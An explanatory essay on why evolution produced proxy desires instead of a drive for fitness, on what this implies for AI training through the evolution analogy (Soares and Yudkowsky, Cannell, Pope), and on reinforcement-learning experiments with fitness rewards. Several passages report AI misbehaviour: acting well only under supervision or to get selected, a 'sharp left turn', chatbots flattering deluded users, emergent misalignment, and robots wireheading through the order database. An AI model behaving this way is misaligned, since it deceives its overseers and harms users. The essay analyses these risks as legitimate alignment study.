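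Their simplest example can be illustrated with how much fat to eat. Suppose ancestral experience points to 10 units a day, the individual's own evidence points to 6, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from the right amount. Let λ be the precision of the ancestral information as a share of the total. The best amount is 10λ + 6(1 − λ), which is 8 if both sources are equally reliable. An individual that valued only offspring would eat 6, because it has only its own evidence. To correct this, its utility function also includes a penalty of λ/(1 − λ) times the squared distance from 10. If the sources are equally reliable, the penalty's weight is 1 and the individual eats 8. If λ is 0.75, the weight is 3 and it eats 9. As the individual's own evidence becomes perfect, the weight shrinks to zero and valuing offspring alone is enough.

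Rayo and Robson also give the example of a hiker crossing Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. The hiker will worry more about polar bears than rivers, even though the rivers are more dangerous in total because there are so many of them. The ancestral information about polar bears is precise because there is hardly ever a good reason to approach one. Crossing a river often makes sense, but the decision depends on what the hiker can see at the time.

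### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an individual has too few offspring to learn reliably from its own results, for example by trying several foods and sticking with whichever was followed by the most offspring. An animal that could learn this way could manage without ancestral information.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use a choice between two options to illustrate the problem. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, for an average of 5/3. Option B has these probabilities reversed, for an average of 4/3. An individual that doesn't know these averages tries each option once and commits to the one that produced more offspring, or tosses a coin if they tie. B produces more offspring with probability 1/9, and the options tie with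 probability 4/9. Since the coin picks B in half of the ties, the individual commits to the worse option with probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. Individuals born with a preference for A never make this mistake, so their type spreads faster.

An animal gets food much more often than it has offspring, so it can learn what leads to food more quickly than what leads to offspring. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) models this as a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose payouts the player doesn't know. Each pull yields some amount of food, and the player's utility for that amount matches the rate at which that much food tends to produce offspring. One lifetime is too short to learn how food affects offspring, but the player inherits a utility function that already reflects this, so it only has to learn which lever yields better amounts of food by comparing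 them over many pulls.

### Objections to these models

Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors ever faced anything like the bandit problem. He also thinks Robson's solution requires too much intelligence. The player has to try the levers in turn, keep a running total of the difference between their payoffs, and commit once the total is large enough. An animal that remembered only its last pull might repeat a lever when the result was satisfying and switch when it wasn't, and it could go on switching forever. In this model, a utility function leads to good choices only when combined with a good memory. Vromen concludes that Robson may have explained the advantage of intelligence, since his players can feel pleasure from the start.

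Vromen also objects to the alternatives Robson compares, which are flexible reasoners with inherited tastes and automata whose genes dictate every choice. Vromen points out that genes can also influence how an animal learns and reasons, so selection may have equipped animals with more than tastes. Both objections are serious for the bandit model as a history of how desires evolved. They weaken the small-sample argument less, because it requires only that offspring are few and depend partly on luck.

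Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept Samuelson and Swinkels's central idea that utility makes up the difference between the benefit an animal expects and the benefit it gets. They object to limiting the animal to what it perceives at the moment, since evolution would surely have made use of memory. They also reject a claim they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that how much an animal likes an act is unrelated to how much the act raises its fitness. They argue that if animals tend to underestimate good acts and overestimate bad ones, making up the difference will lead them to like the good acts and dislike the bad. But Samuelson and Swinkels also expect choices with a large expected value to tend to have a large utility, so the two sides are closer than Korb and Brumley suggest.

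Korb and Brumley also argue that feelings evolved before prediction, because feelings require neither memory nor learning, and that the early likes and dislikes remained after prediction evolved. They tested this with a population of simulated agents that chose between two actions and reproduced at fixed success rates. Each agent inherited a utility for one of the actions and an estimate of how likely each action was to succeed. Korb and Brumley controlled when the utilities and estimates could start to evolve, and ran each simulation for 501 steps.

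In one set of runs, the agents initially underestimated the benefit of the action. When utility evolved from the start and their estimates from step 150, the average utility of the action ended at 0.838, nearly as high as when the estimates never evolved (0.876). When the estimates evolved from the start and utility from step 150, it ended at only 0.402. Utility's shorter time to evolve can't explain the whole difference, because utility reached 0.561 when both started evolving at step 150.

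These results fit Yudkowsky's historical explanation, since tastes that came first largely survived after prediction improved. But the success rates never changed during a run, so the simulation doesn't show how long a taste would last once it became harmful.

### Would an AI need proxies?

Most of these obstacles look smaller for an AI. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including textbooks on evolution, nutrition and economics, so it can have the concept of fitness and much of the relevant causal knowledge before anyone trains it to pursue a goal. It would be in or near the top row of Rayo and Robson's table. Its engineers can also tell it facts in plain words, which the principal in Rayo and Robson's model cannot do, and they can redesign the whole system. The small-sample problem is smaller too, because 10,000 delivery robots can share what each one learns.

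Samuelson and Swinkels show that an agent with a full understanding of causes and probabilities does strictly better if it values only descendants than if it also values acts such as eating. The economists' case for proxies would therefore not apply to an AI that understood the world completely, and engineers who wanted to build Yudkowsky's pure fitness maximiser would have no reason to give such an AI any other goals.

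But having the concept of fitness doesn't make fitness a goal. An epidemiologist knows what helps a virus spread and uses that knowledge to stop it. People who study evolutionary biology keep their other desires, such as a liking for chocolate. An AI that already had other goals could likewise treat fitness as one more fact about the world. We can use the information argument to work out when fitness would work well as a goal, but we need to know how an AI was trained to say whether it has that goal.

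An AI can also have the concept of fitness without knowing which acts will raise its own. Yudkowsky remarks that an agent that tried to maximise inclusive fitness without detailed knowledge of what causes reproductive success would "fall flat on its face". Suppose a delivery robot wants as many robots of its design as possible to exist in ten years. Whether it should wait ten minutes for a late customer depends on rival products, future laws and what the company's managers will think, none of which a textbook covers. Sharing experience helps the robots answer questions about customers, because they meet thousands of them. It helps much less in predicting whether the company will renew or drop the design, a decision it may make only once a year. The robot would therefore have to rely on intermediate measures such as customer satisfaction.

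Limited computing power has the same effect even with complete information. Robson's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It had the rules of chess and a definition of winning, but it could not search every possible game to the end. Instead, it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by each side's remaining pieces and their placement. Robson suggests that utility for things like food plays a role in animals similar to that of these scores.

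A chess program, however, values its queen as a means to winning and will sacrifice the queen if it finds a forced checkmate, whereas the animal with a y of 0.1 eats even when it correctly believes that eating will reduce its chance of reproducing. Uncertainty and limited computing power give an AI a reason to use proxies as estimates that it can abandon when it learns more, but not a reason to value customer satisfaction for its own sake.

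A terminal proxy becomes useful when an AI systematically misjudges its evidence and can't correct the error. Suppose the delivery robot trusts its map too much and its camera too little, and so gives up on too many deliveries. Training that strengthens whatever gets parcels delivered might fix the robot's estimates, or it might make the robot value reaching the door for its own sake. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since in Samuelson and Swinkels's model tastes can still be useful when the animal has a better general rule. But that result depends on the animal using one rule for all its evidence, so an AI that knew how far to trust each of its sources would have no such error for a terminal proxy to offset.

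The order of training may also matter. Developers usually train a language model to predict text before they reward it for particular behaviour, whereas animals probably had rewards long before they could reason about distant consequences. In Korb and Brumley's simulation, tastes ended up weaker when prediction came first, but they didn't disappear. This is only weak evidence about large neural networks, because each simulated agent had just one taste and two estimates.

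If the robot did come to value reaching the door, a software update that corrected its trust in the map wouldn't remove that preference. The robot would then attempt some deliveries that it correctly judged too dangerous, and its engineers would have to find and train away the preference separately.

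## What does human behaviour show about training AI?

Many people who understand how reproduction works use contraception to avoid it. Some writers on AI risk argue that if selection for fitness produced minds that want other things, training an AI for a goal may also produce an AI that wants other things. Critics reply that evolution is too unlike AI training to provide much evidence about it. The dispute matters for any proposal to give a machine fitness as its goal, because developers can do this only if training produces the motive they train for.

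### The analogy step by step

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares make the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Over a very long time, natural selection favoured those of our ancestors whose genes spread best.
2. The result was a mind that can plan far ahead and can understand what fitness is.
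3. That mind does not plan for fitness. People eat for pleasure and have sex while using contraception.
4. So a process that selects hard for X can produce a capable mind that does not want X.
5. AI training also selects for outward behaviour, so an AI that behaves well in training may not want what its developers want.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the book argues against the intuition that developers who keep selecting friendly responses will end up with a friendly AI.

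On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained why the mismatch might stay hidden at first. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat well, because the sweet and fatty foods around them were nourishing. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the small gap between what they pursued and what was good for them grew large. Soares expects something similar of AIs that are helpful today. He calls the most abrupt version of this a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, predicts that such an AI would pursue something that looks pointless to us, with human extinction as a side effect.

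Caring about children is different from caring about fitness, so the third step can hold even though most people want children and care deeply about them. Unusual choices show the difference. A man who donated to sperm banks as often as he could might have hundreds of children with almost no effort or expense, yet few men show much interest. Suppose a surgeon offered to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that was better at choosing safe places with plenty of food, and to make the patient attractive enough to compensate for any mates who disliked the change. A fitness maximiser would accept, but most people would refuse. If children could move their minds into computers and leave their DNA behind, few parents would feel that they had lost nearly everything they valued.

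People draw both weak and strong conclusions from this evidence. The most modest is that optimising for X need not produce a mind that wants X. Humans are a clear example, and one is enough to establish the point. A stronger claim is that AI training will probably fail in the same way, but we can't estimate that probability from a single species, especially for a different learning process. Soares and Yudkowsky go further and expect the failure to be catastrophic. Whether it would be depends on how much an AI's motives would overlap with ours and how far they would diverge once the AI was powerful enough to reshape the world.

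### Did evolution succeed after all?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he judges evolution by its results, measured by the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. "Alignment" here means that a system's goals match those of whoever or whatever shaped it. Cannell regards humans as an enormous alignment success, regardless of their motives for eating or having sex.

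Cannell also notes that the archaeological record has no traces of earlier species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing, such as the ruins of dinosaur cities. If intelligence usually broke the link between desire and reproduction, there might be some. He grants that we could not be here to look if this had happened to our own ancestors. The absence of traces is also weak evidence because we would find none if no earlier species had become intelligent enough to build a city.

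Readers who replied to Cannell objected that selection works on relative fitness, so a gene can spread even while it shrinks the population. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 0.05 more surviving offspring than non-carriers, but the gene lowers everyone's average as it becomes more common. While it is rare, non-carriers average 1.05 offspring and carriers 1.10. The carriers' advantage spreads the gene until everyone has it, at which point the average is 0.90 and the population shrinks by 10% a generation.

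Cannell answers that groups and species full of such genes die out, so selection acts on groups and species too. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue between the two, his main critic disputes how much this matters, arguing that nearly all the selection that shaped human brains was among members of the same species. That seems right, because species are few and long-lived, which gives selection far fewer chances to act among them than among individuals.

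Changing the measure of fitness does not settle the disagreement, though, because Cannell thinks humans have succeeded so far by any reasonable definition. The more serious objection is that people knowingly forgo descendants. Cannell replies that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so individual failure is normal and even necessary for selection to work. His critic thinks the relevant question is whether the individual would have reproduced if it had tried. A couple who could raise a child and choose not to have shown that they want something else more, unlike a male elephant seal that fights for mates and loses.

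The critic also doubts that the size of the human population shows what people want. People developed farming and medicine for their own reasons, and larger populations followed. To learn what people want, we should look at what they do when they have more freedom to choose, and in many rich countries birth rates have fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. Cannell refuses to count predicted failures as evidence because they have not happened yet. But we cannot learn from the past which measure of success will matter, because human history so far fits a process that maximises DNA molecules just as well as one that maximises copies of genetic information in any medium. If people one day stored their genomes on computers and gave up DNA, the result would be a great success by the second measure and a total failure by the first.

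Cannell is right that motives other than fitness can serve fitness well for a long time, as a delivery robot's pursuit of smiles may increase sales. He adds that a brain running on about 20 watts could not have calculated its fitness well, so a mixture of proxies was the better design. This agrees with the economists' models of why animals have tastes. But fitness is still not the motive, and an outcome that depends on proxies lasts only while pursuing the proxies still produces it.

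Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AIs. Individual quirks tend to cancel out across a large population, so humanity as a whole can do well in terms of fitness even if almost no individual aims at it. Cannell concedes that if a single AI quickly took over the world, the comparison would be with one medieval person who gained magical powers. He puts the chance that the world this person created would still score reasonably well on human fitness at between 50% and 90%, and he accepts that similar odds for AI would mean a high risk of disaster.

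By the end of the dialogue, the critic no longer thought it made sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution does not plan and has no utility function to be aligned with. He kept a looser version of the analogy, in which a process selects very hard for one thing and produces an optimiser that pursues another.

### Is fitness a target or a measure?

Even the looser form assumes that evolution selected for one thing. Another objection is that it did not, and that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours any given trait.

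A breeder who likes pale moths might start with 100 moths whose colour depends on a gene with a light version and a dark version. Each moth has two copies of the gene. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 with one of each and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the fitness figures reflect how strongly this preference affected each version of the gene, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness.

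The favoured trait can change in nature too. Soot from English factories once gave dark peppered moths better camouflage than pale ones, and the pale moths became common again when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, which gives them an advantage while their neighbours lack the antidote. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that stop. Later the antidote becomes a waste too, and once it has disappeared, making the toxin is an advantage again.

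On this view, selection favoured ancestors who wanted food, sex, children, status and many other things, and people still want them, so there was never a single X that humans failed to adopt. People also weighed children against other aims long before modern contraception. Some foraging peoples, for example, kept their families small through infanticide or neglect. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them. If evolution produced a fairly lasting desire for children even though selection pressures kept changing, then developers who keep their criterion constant should do better.

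But infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a great deal of the mother's energy, so the pill and the condom did make it easier for people to limit their families. The sperm-bank example also supports the analogy. Men lack a strong desire to donate because no sperm banks existed when selection was shaping their desires, and AI training likewise can't reinforce the right response to a situation that never comes up in training.

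Old desires can also lead to new behaviour. Curiosity, fear of death and concern for others are ancient, but they eventually led people to wipe out smallpox, using vaccines and international organisations that their distant ancestors could not have imagined. An AI could likewise keep every drive it had in training and still do things its developers had never seen. People in the ancient world would arguably have welcomed the end of a deadly disease, but that is reassuring about an AI only if its drives are good to begin with.

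How constant evolution's criterion was depends partly on how abstractly we describe it. We could say that selection always favoured reproduction and only the means varied, just as a program learning the board game Go is always learning to win, even though an opening that beats weak opponents may fail against strong ones. But every step of the Go program's training pushes it towards the same kind of final position, with more territory than its opponent, whereas selection gave animals a collection of separate drives.

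So a constant criterion probably helps, but it isn't enough. Researchers trained a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right corner. The criterion had stayed the same throughout training, but every success had fitted both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner.

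### Does evolution train minds or the way they learn?

The analogy compares natural selection to the algorithm that trains an AI. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* illustrates this with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, the learning procedure, edits an inner algorithm that takes the screen as input and chooses moves. In humans, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain.

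Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this pairing leaves out a layer, because human brains also learn during their owners' lives. He sets out three layers in a longer essay, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*:

| What it does | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
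| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations |

Evolution changes the genome, which builds the brain's reward circuits and its rules for learning. It has little direct influence on what each person then learns, including most of what they come to value, and nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. AI training, by contrast, changes the weights, where the system stores its knowledge and habits. Pope compares evolution's task to getting a plane to a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour reward circuits that made people value it.

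He also rejects the usual account of ice cream, in which evolution trained humans to seek gazelle meat and honey, and that training failed in a world with ice cream. Nobody who eats ice cream today grew up in the ancestral environment. A modern child, whose reward circuits respond to sugar and fat, eats ice cream, enjoys it and wants more. Pope sees two separate training runs, one that rewarded learners for eating gazelle and one that rewarded them for eating ice cream, so it is no surprise that they ended up with different tastes. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He doesn't claim that this is easy, because the reward often comes from another learned system whose exact behaviour its makers don't know.

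Pope explains humanity's sudden rise in ability in a similar way. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. For most of history, almost everything a person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it through culture, they accumulated knowledge roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution could. Developers already spend most of their computing power on the model's own learning, so he sees no comparable untapped source of progress for AI. Pope still thinks that AIs could bring about rapid progress in another way, by speeding up AI research.

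*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* disputes Pope's conclusion that the human case should play no part in forecasts about AI. It argues that we would have almost no historical comparisons left if we threw out every one whose mechanism we understood and did not find in AI. Pope's argument removes one cause of a sudden jump, but AI training could still have other causes of failure that produce a similar result.

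One such cause is ambiguous feedback. In the ancestral environment, seeking nourishing food and seeking sweet, fatty food led to nearly the same meals, so selection could hardly favour the reward circuits behind one over those behind the other. Developers can face the same problem even when training acts directly on a system's weights. If every honest answer in training also pleased the person who asked, training would reinforce honesty and a wish to please equally.

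In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist grants that gradient-based training differs from natural selection but thinks the differences don't change the lesson he draws. He keeps returning to evolution because it is our only example of an outer process that produced a general intelligence. Pope thinks learning within a human life is a more informative comparison, with billions of examples instead of one.

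That comparison does not remove the problem. Many people would refuse a drug that kept them in constant pleasure for life, although it would trigger their reward circuits more than anything else they could do. People learn from reward without coming to want reward above all. Pope himself thinks that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. He notes that the human brain learns to predict what its eyes will see next, yet nobody wants to sit in a dark room where every prediction comes true. Language models learn to predict text, and he sees no sign that they want to predict it.

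Pope and pessimists such as Soares and Yudkowsky therefore agree that the objective a system is trained on need not become its motive, but they disagree about what motives develop instead. Pope expects a trained system to keep doing the kinds of things that earned it rewards, so it should behave well if good behaviour was rewarded. Soares and Yudkowsky expect its motives to lead to the rewarded behaviour only until it has a better way to satisfy them.

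### Which differences between evolution and training matter?

Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent. For each example or batch, the procedure calculates which small change to each weight would improve performance, and makes those changes. Evolution, by contrast, acts on genes and depends on random mutations.

Gradient descent changes the system that will act, so a developer who sees a bad habit can train directly against it. Evolution could only adjust the reward circuits of the next generation and leave the rest to experience. Training directly against bad habits makes misalignment less likely wherever developers can recognise bad behaviour, but it doesn't let them choose the system's motive. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, elsewhere in the book's supplement, points out that both gradient descent and evolution adjust inner parameters blindly to produce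 an outward behaviour.

Training also gives far more feedback than evolution does. Evolution gets one noisy count of offspring per life, whereas a language model learning to predict text gets the right answer after every word. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that these targeted corrections should remove unwanted habits much more efficiently than breeding can. The advantage shrinks in reinforcement learning, where the system learns how well its own action scored but not how the alternatives would have. Dense feedback makes mistakes less likely in the situations that training covers, but gives much weaker assurance about other situations. A few recent rewards also seldom change a person's personality as much as training can change a model's behaviour. The same essay mentions emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area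 makes it behave badly in unrelated ones.

The mouse in the maze shows that a system trained on a steady criterion can still learn a proxy. Developers' criteria are also less steady than the comparison with evolution suggests. They reward a chatbot for accuracy, caution and conversations that users enjoy, and these can conflict. The essay on selective breeding blames the reward for enjoyable conversations when chatbots go along with a distressed user's delusions. In such cases, the chatbot has successfully learned the flattery that its training rewarded. Stability therefore makes misalignment less likely only when the criterion is good, since a steady but mistaken criterion will instil the wrong habit more reliably.

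A larger difference is that a language model, unlike early humans, already has the concept of fitness and can also describe in detail what its developers hope for. Training can therefore connect such concepts to the model's behaviour, which evolution could not do, and this makes one kind of misalignment less likely. But knowing about a motive doesn't give a system that motive. A model that had memorised a statement of good values word for word could still play a hostile character from its training text. Understanding the selection criterion also makes possible another kind of misalignment, which early humans could not have shown, in which a fitness-seeking AI behaves well because it knows that good behaviour will get it selected.

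Developers can also inspect a system, test it in situations they design and retrain it if they dislike the result. They resemble dog breeders, who chose both the animals and the conditions they lived in. Evolution has no foresight, and it corrects a harmful desire only over many generations, as those who have the desire leave fewer descendants. Developers' ability to intervene reduces the risk as long as they can see the fault and remain in control. It is uncertain how visible faults will be. According to AI Frontiers, engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights relate to its behaviour than biologists know about how a string of DNA relates to an animal's. Tests can also miss faults, because a system that acts well under supervision may act differently without it.

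These differences give developers much better tools than evolution had, so the human case is a poor guide to how often training will fail. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the analogy is no longer useful at all. We can now watch how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than an inference from prehistoric humans. That is a good reason to use experiments to judge how likely misalignment is. But the human case still refutes the assumption that a system will want whatever its developers train it for.

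### Training a machine to want fitness

If the delivery company did want its robots to be motivated by fitness, and so rewarded them for new orders instead of on-time deliveries, it would lose some of the advantages that developers usually have over evolution. A robot can learn within seconds whether it has dropped a parcel, but months may pass before a customer's experience leads to an order, and by then thousands of other events will have influenced the customer's decision.

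Training examples would also be scarce. In Pope's view, how easily developers can instil a tendency depends largely on how much data they have demonstrating it. Human writing is full of people who keep promises, look after strangers or follow instructions. It also contains plenty of explanations of fitness, but very few convincing examples of anyone who cares only about how many copies of themselves exist. A language model inside the robot would therefore start out able to define the goal well, but with little practice in acting on it.

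The company would also have to design the training to separate fitness from everything that usually accompanies it. In a growing market, a successful design gains both in total numbers and in its share of sales, so a robot could learn to pursue either. It could also learn to pursue smiling customers, high ratings or the figure in the company's order database. Any of these goals would earn it points during training. Its behaviour would not reveal which goal it had learned until later, perhaps when the market shrank or the robot gained access to the database.

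Some of these failures would be welcome. A robot that came to care about its customers might be safer than the fitness maximiser the company had ordered. But the company couldn't rely on getting such a robot any more than it could rely on success. To find out which motives the robot had, the company would have to test it in situations where the possible motives conflict, such as when pleasing a customer who will never buy a robot would mean annoying one who is about to order fifty.

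## How can fitness be written as a reward, and what do agents do with it?

Fitness describes what happens to a population over whole lifetimes, but a reinforcement learner needs a reward after every action. The delay between a delivery and the order it leads to is one example of this problem. In animals, evolved feelings such as hunger provide the more frequent signal. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that evolving such rewards on a computer takes a lot of computation, because the programmer has to try out each candidate reward function on a population that lives and learns under it. The search also has no clear end, because whenever some agents change their behaviour, they change what counts as fit for the others.

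A programmer could improve agents by breeding alone, scoring each agent's whole life and copying the best, but one score per life provides little information. The programmer could instead write fitness as a reward that agents receive at every step, so that they improve through learning alone.

### A reward for staying alive

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from the probability that an agent is still alive after some number of steps. If its chances of surviving each step are p₁, p₂ and so on, its chance of surviving them all is their product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

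log(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

The reward at each step is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the agent will be alive at the next step, given its present state. It is 0 if survival is certain and negative otherwise, for example −0.105 for a 90% chance and −0.693 for a 50% chance. The agent never receives a positive reward, even for eating.

Yoshida proves that the expected total reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, but the policy with the highest expected reward isn't always the one that gives the agent the best chance of survival. Suppose one plan gives the agent a 40% chance of surviving, and another leads with equal probability to a state with a 90% chance or a state with a 10% chance, which is 50% overall. The second plan has an expected reward of −1.20, against −0.92 for the first, so the agent chooses the first plan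 even though it is less likely to survive.

The experiment took place on a grid of nine squares, with food on one square and poison on another. The agent's battery lost one point per step and gained five when the agent ate the food. At battery level E, the agent survived the next step with probability exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), and eating poison halved this. The reward was the natural logarithm of the survival probability, which is −(E − 60)²/1000, with a further loss of 0.693 for poison. Survival therefore amounted to homeostasis, keeping the battery near 60. The agent had a 20% chance of surviving the next step with either a full battery or one at 20.

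At first, the agent did not know which object was food. It learned by keeping a table of the reward it expected from each action in each situation. Yoshida paused the training after every 1,000 lives to test the agent on 1,000 more. Its median lifetime grew, it kept its battery near 60, and the median number of poisonous objects it ate was zero. The median lifetime of an agent that acted at random never exceeded about 25 steps.

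The comparison with a random agent shows that an agent can learn from this reward, but not that the reward works better than one an engineer might have made up. Yoshida criticises hand-made rewards because they don't guarantee the intended behaviour, yet the survival probabilities in the experiment were also made by hand. An engineer who wanted to use the formula for a delivery robot would have to estimate its chance of destruction in every state, and any mistake in the estimates would become part of the robot's objective. The formula also covers only one agent's survival, so a robot would gain no reward from copying itself.

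### A reward for living relatives

Abrantes and colleagues reward an agent for the copies of its genes in the population. Each agent carries a string of numbers as its genome, and the kinship between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genomes match. At every step of its life, an agent receives a reward equal to the sum of its kinship with all living agents, including a kinship of 1 with itself.

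If rewards stopped at death, an agent would have no reason to leave its family in a good position. The formula therefore adds a final reward when the agent dies, equal to the sum of the kinship-weighted counts at all later steps, with each count multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the agent leaves ten exact copies that survive forever, the final reward is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Calculating it directly would mean continuing to run the world after each death. With at most 100 agents and a γ of 0.9, it takes 88 more steps to get within 0.1 of the right answer. The researchers instead used the surviving relatives' predictions of future reward, weighted by kinship.

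The test world for this reward was a 50 by 50 grid that began with five unrelated agents. Each agent had to eat one unit of food per step and could attack a neighbour, taking half its food if the neighbour died. Agents could breed between ages 5 and 40 and died of old age soon after 50. In the simpler version, a genome had one gene and children were exact copies, so any two agents were either full kin or unrelated.

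The agents went through four stages. They first learned to find food and to attack every agent they met, since all of them were strangers. Then they began to breed, met relatives more often and attacked those too, which shortened their lives. Next they learned to recognise and spare their kin, and the average lifespan reached its peak. Finally, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives kill and eat them. This gave food to agents that could still breed, so the population grew although the average lifespan fell.

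To test whether the cannibalism helped, Abrantes and colleagues blocked all attacks within one family. In the fourth stage, the family shrank without the attacks. At an earlier stage it did better without them, presumably because its members had been killing relatives who could still breed. The agents' self-sacrifice also distinguishes this reward from Yoshida's, under which no agent would gain by letting another eat it.

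For the main run, the researchers replaced the reward with a count of the food an agent and its relatives collected. Bad foraging lowers this count immediately, whereas the original reward, a count of living relatives, falls only once the family begins to starve. The proxy made training faster, even though the simulation was built to reward fitness directly. With the original reward, the same four stages appeared, but less smoothly. Families that had fallen behind caught up and disrupted the others, in episodes the researchers called the First and Second Family Wars.

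They also compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples many versions of a network, scores each on its whole performance and shifts its sampling towards the best. For this test they used the original reward and a smaller network, since CMA-ES becomes slow with large ones. The reward-trained agents reached larger populations, lived longer and had more births. The CMA-ES families moved diagonally around the world in a line, which worked well when no other family was left, because the food had time to grow back. When the two best families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families soon died out.

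CMA-ES wasn't designed for worlds in which the opponents also learn, so the result doesn't show that learning from a fitness reward beats evolution in general. The diagonal line is also relevant to the hope that a fitness reward in a nature-like world will eventually produce human-like intelligence, which is part of the motivation for this research. Glukhov objects to a similar claim by pointing out that plants are the most successful organisms by mass, since they make up most of the living matter on Earth. A fitness reward favours intelligence only where simpler strategies fail.

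In the harder version of the world, each agent had 32 genes and two parents, so kinship could take 33 values. The agents learned to gather in one region to find mates, and the founders' genes survived better as training went on. All the agents used the same policy because there were too many possible genomes to train a separate policy for each. The agents fought, bred and died to spread genes that had no effect on their bodies or their policy and only determined who counted as family.

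Abrantes and colleagues note that such a reward is possible only in a simulation, where the program that runs the world can count every relative. The delivery company could count its robots in a database, but that would make wireheading possible.

### A reward weighted by similarity

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) uses the same measure of genetic similarity, but first tests it on simple games instead of whole lives. In each game, an agent can give up an amount c of its own payoff to give its partner a benefit b. Its reward is its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by their similarity h.

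One experiment used 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six two-valued genes, and each agent learned a separate response to every partner. The agents learned to help partners whose genetic similarity to them exceeded c/b, the ratio of the helper's loss to the partner's gain, in line with Hamilton's rule. For example, if the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 2.5, agents should help partners who share at least three of their six genes. Without the similarity term in their reward, the agents didn't help any of their partners.

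This agreement is expected, because the rule follows directly from the reward. Helping adds h × b − c to the helper's reward, so a competent learner will help whenever that is positive, and these learners showed in the experiment that they were competent.

A second experiment, with eight communities of eight identical agents, gave less predictable results. The agents couldn't tell their partners apart, so each had to help everyone or no one. Helping spread more when most contacts were within communities, although some helping appeared even without the similarity term.

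Rosseau and colleagues then propose three rewards for a richer game, Neural MMO, in which agents search for food and water, fight and breed. They have not tested them there:

- The combined reward pays an agent, at each step, the sum of its similarity to every living agent. It is the same as the reward that Abrantes and colleagues pay during an agent's life.
- The replication reward pays the change in that sum since the previous step, so births add to it and deaths subtract from it.
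- The longevity reward pays the sum of the agent's similarity to every distinct genome alive, however many copies of each genome exist.

Suppose there are three agents, A with the genome 1111, B with 1110 and C with 0001. A shares three of its four genes with B and one with C, while B and C share none. If C dies, the combined reward changes as follows:

| | All three alive | After C's death | Replication reward |
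|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 2 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.75 + 1 + 0 = 1.75 | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 | 0 |

When C dies, A loses 0.25 points per step under the combined reward, or 0.25 points once under the replication reward. B loses nothing under either. If B had died instead, A would have lost 0.75 points and C nothing.

Now suppose A has a child after C's death. If the child is an exact copy, A's combined reward rises by 1, to 2.75, but its longevity reward stays at 1.75 because the genome 1111 was already present. If the child's genome is 1101, A's longevity reward rises by 0.75. An altered copy therefore raises A's longevity reward immediately, while an exact copy helps only by keeping the genome present if A dies. An agent that could choose its children's genomes might produce many slightly altered copies of itself, which is an odd result for a reward meant to preserve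 a genome.

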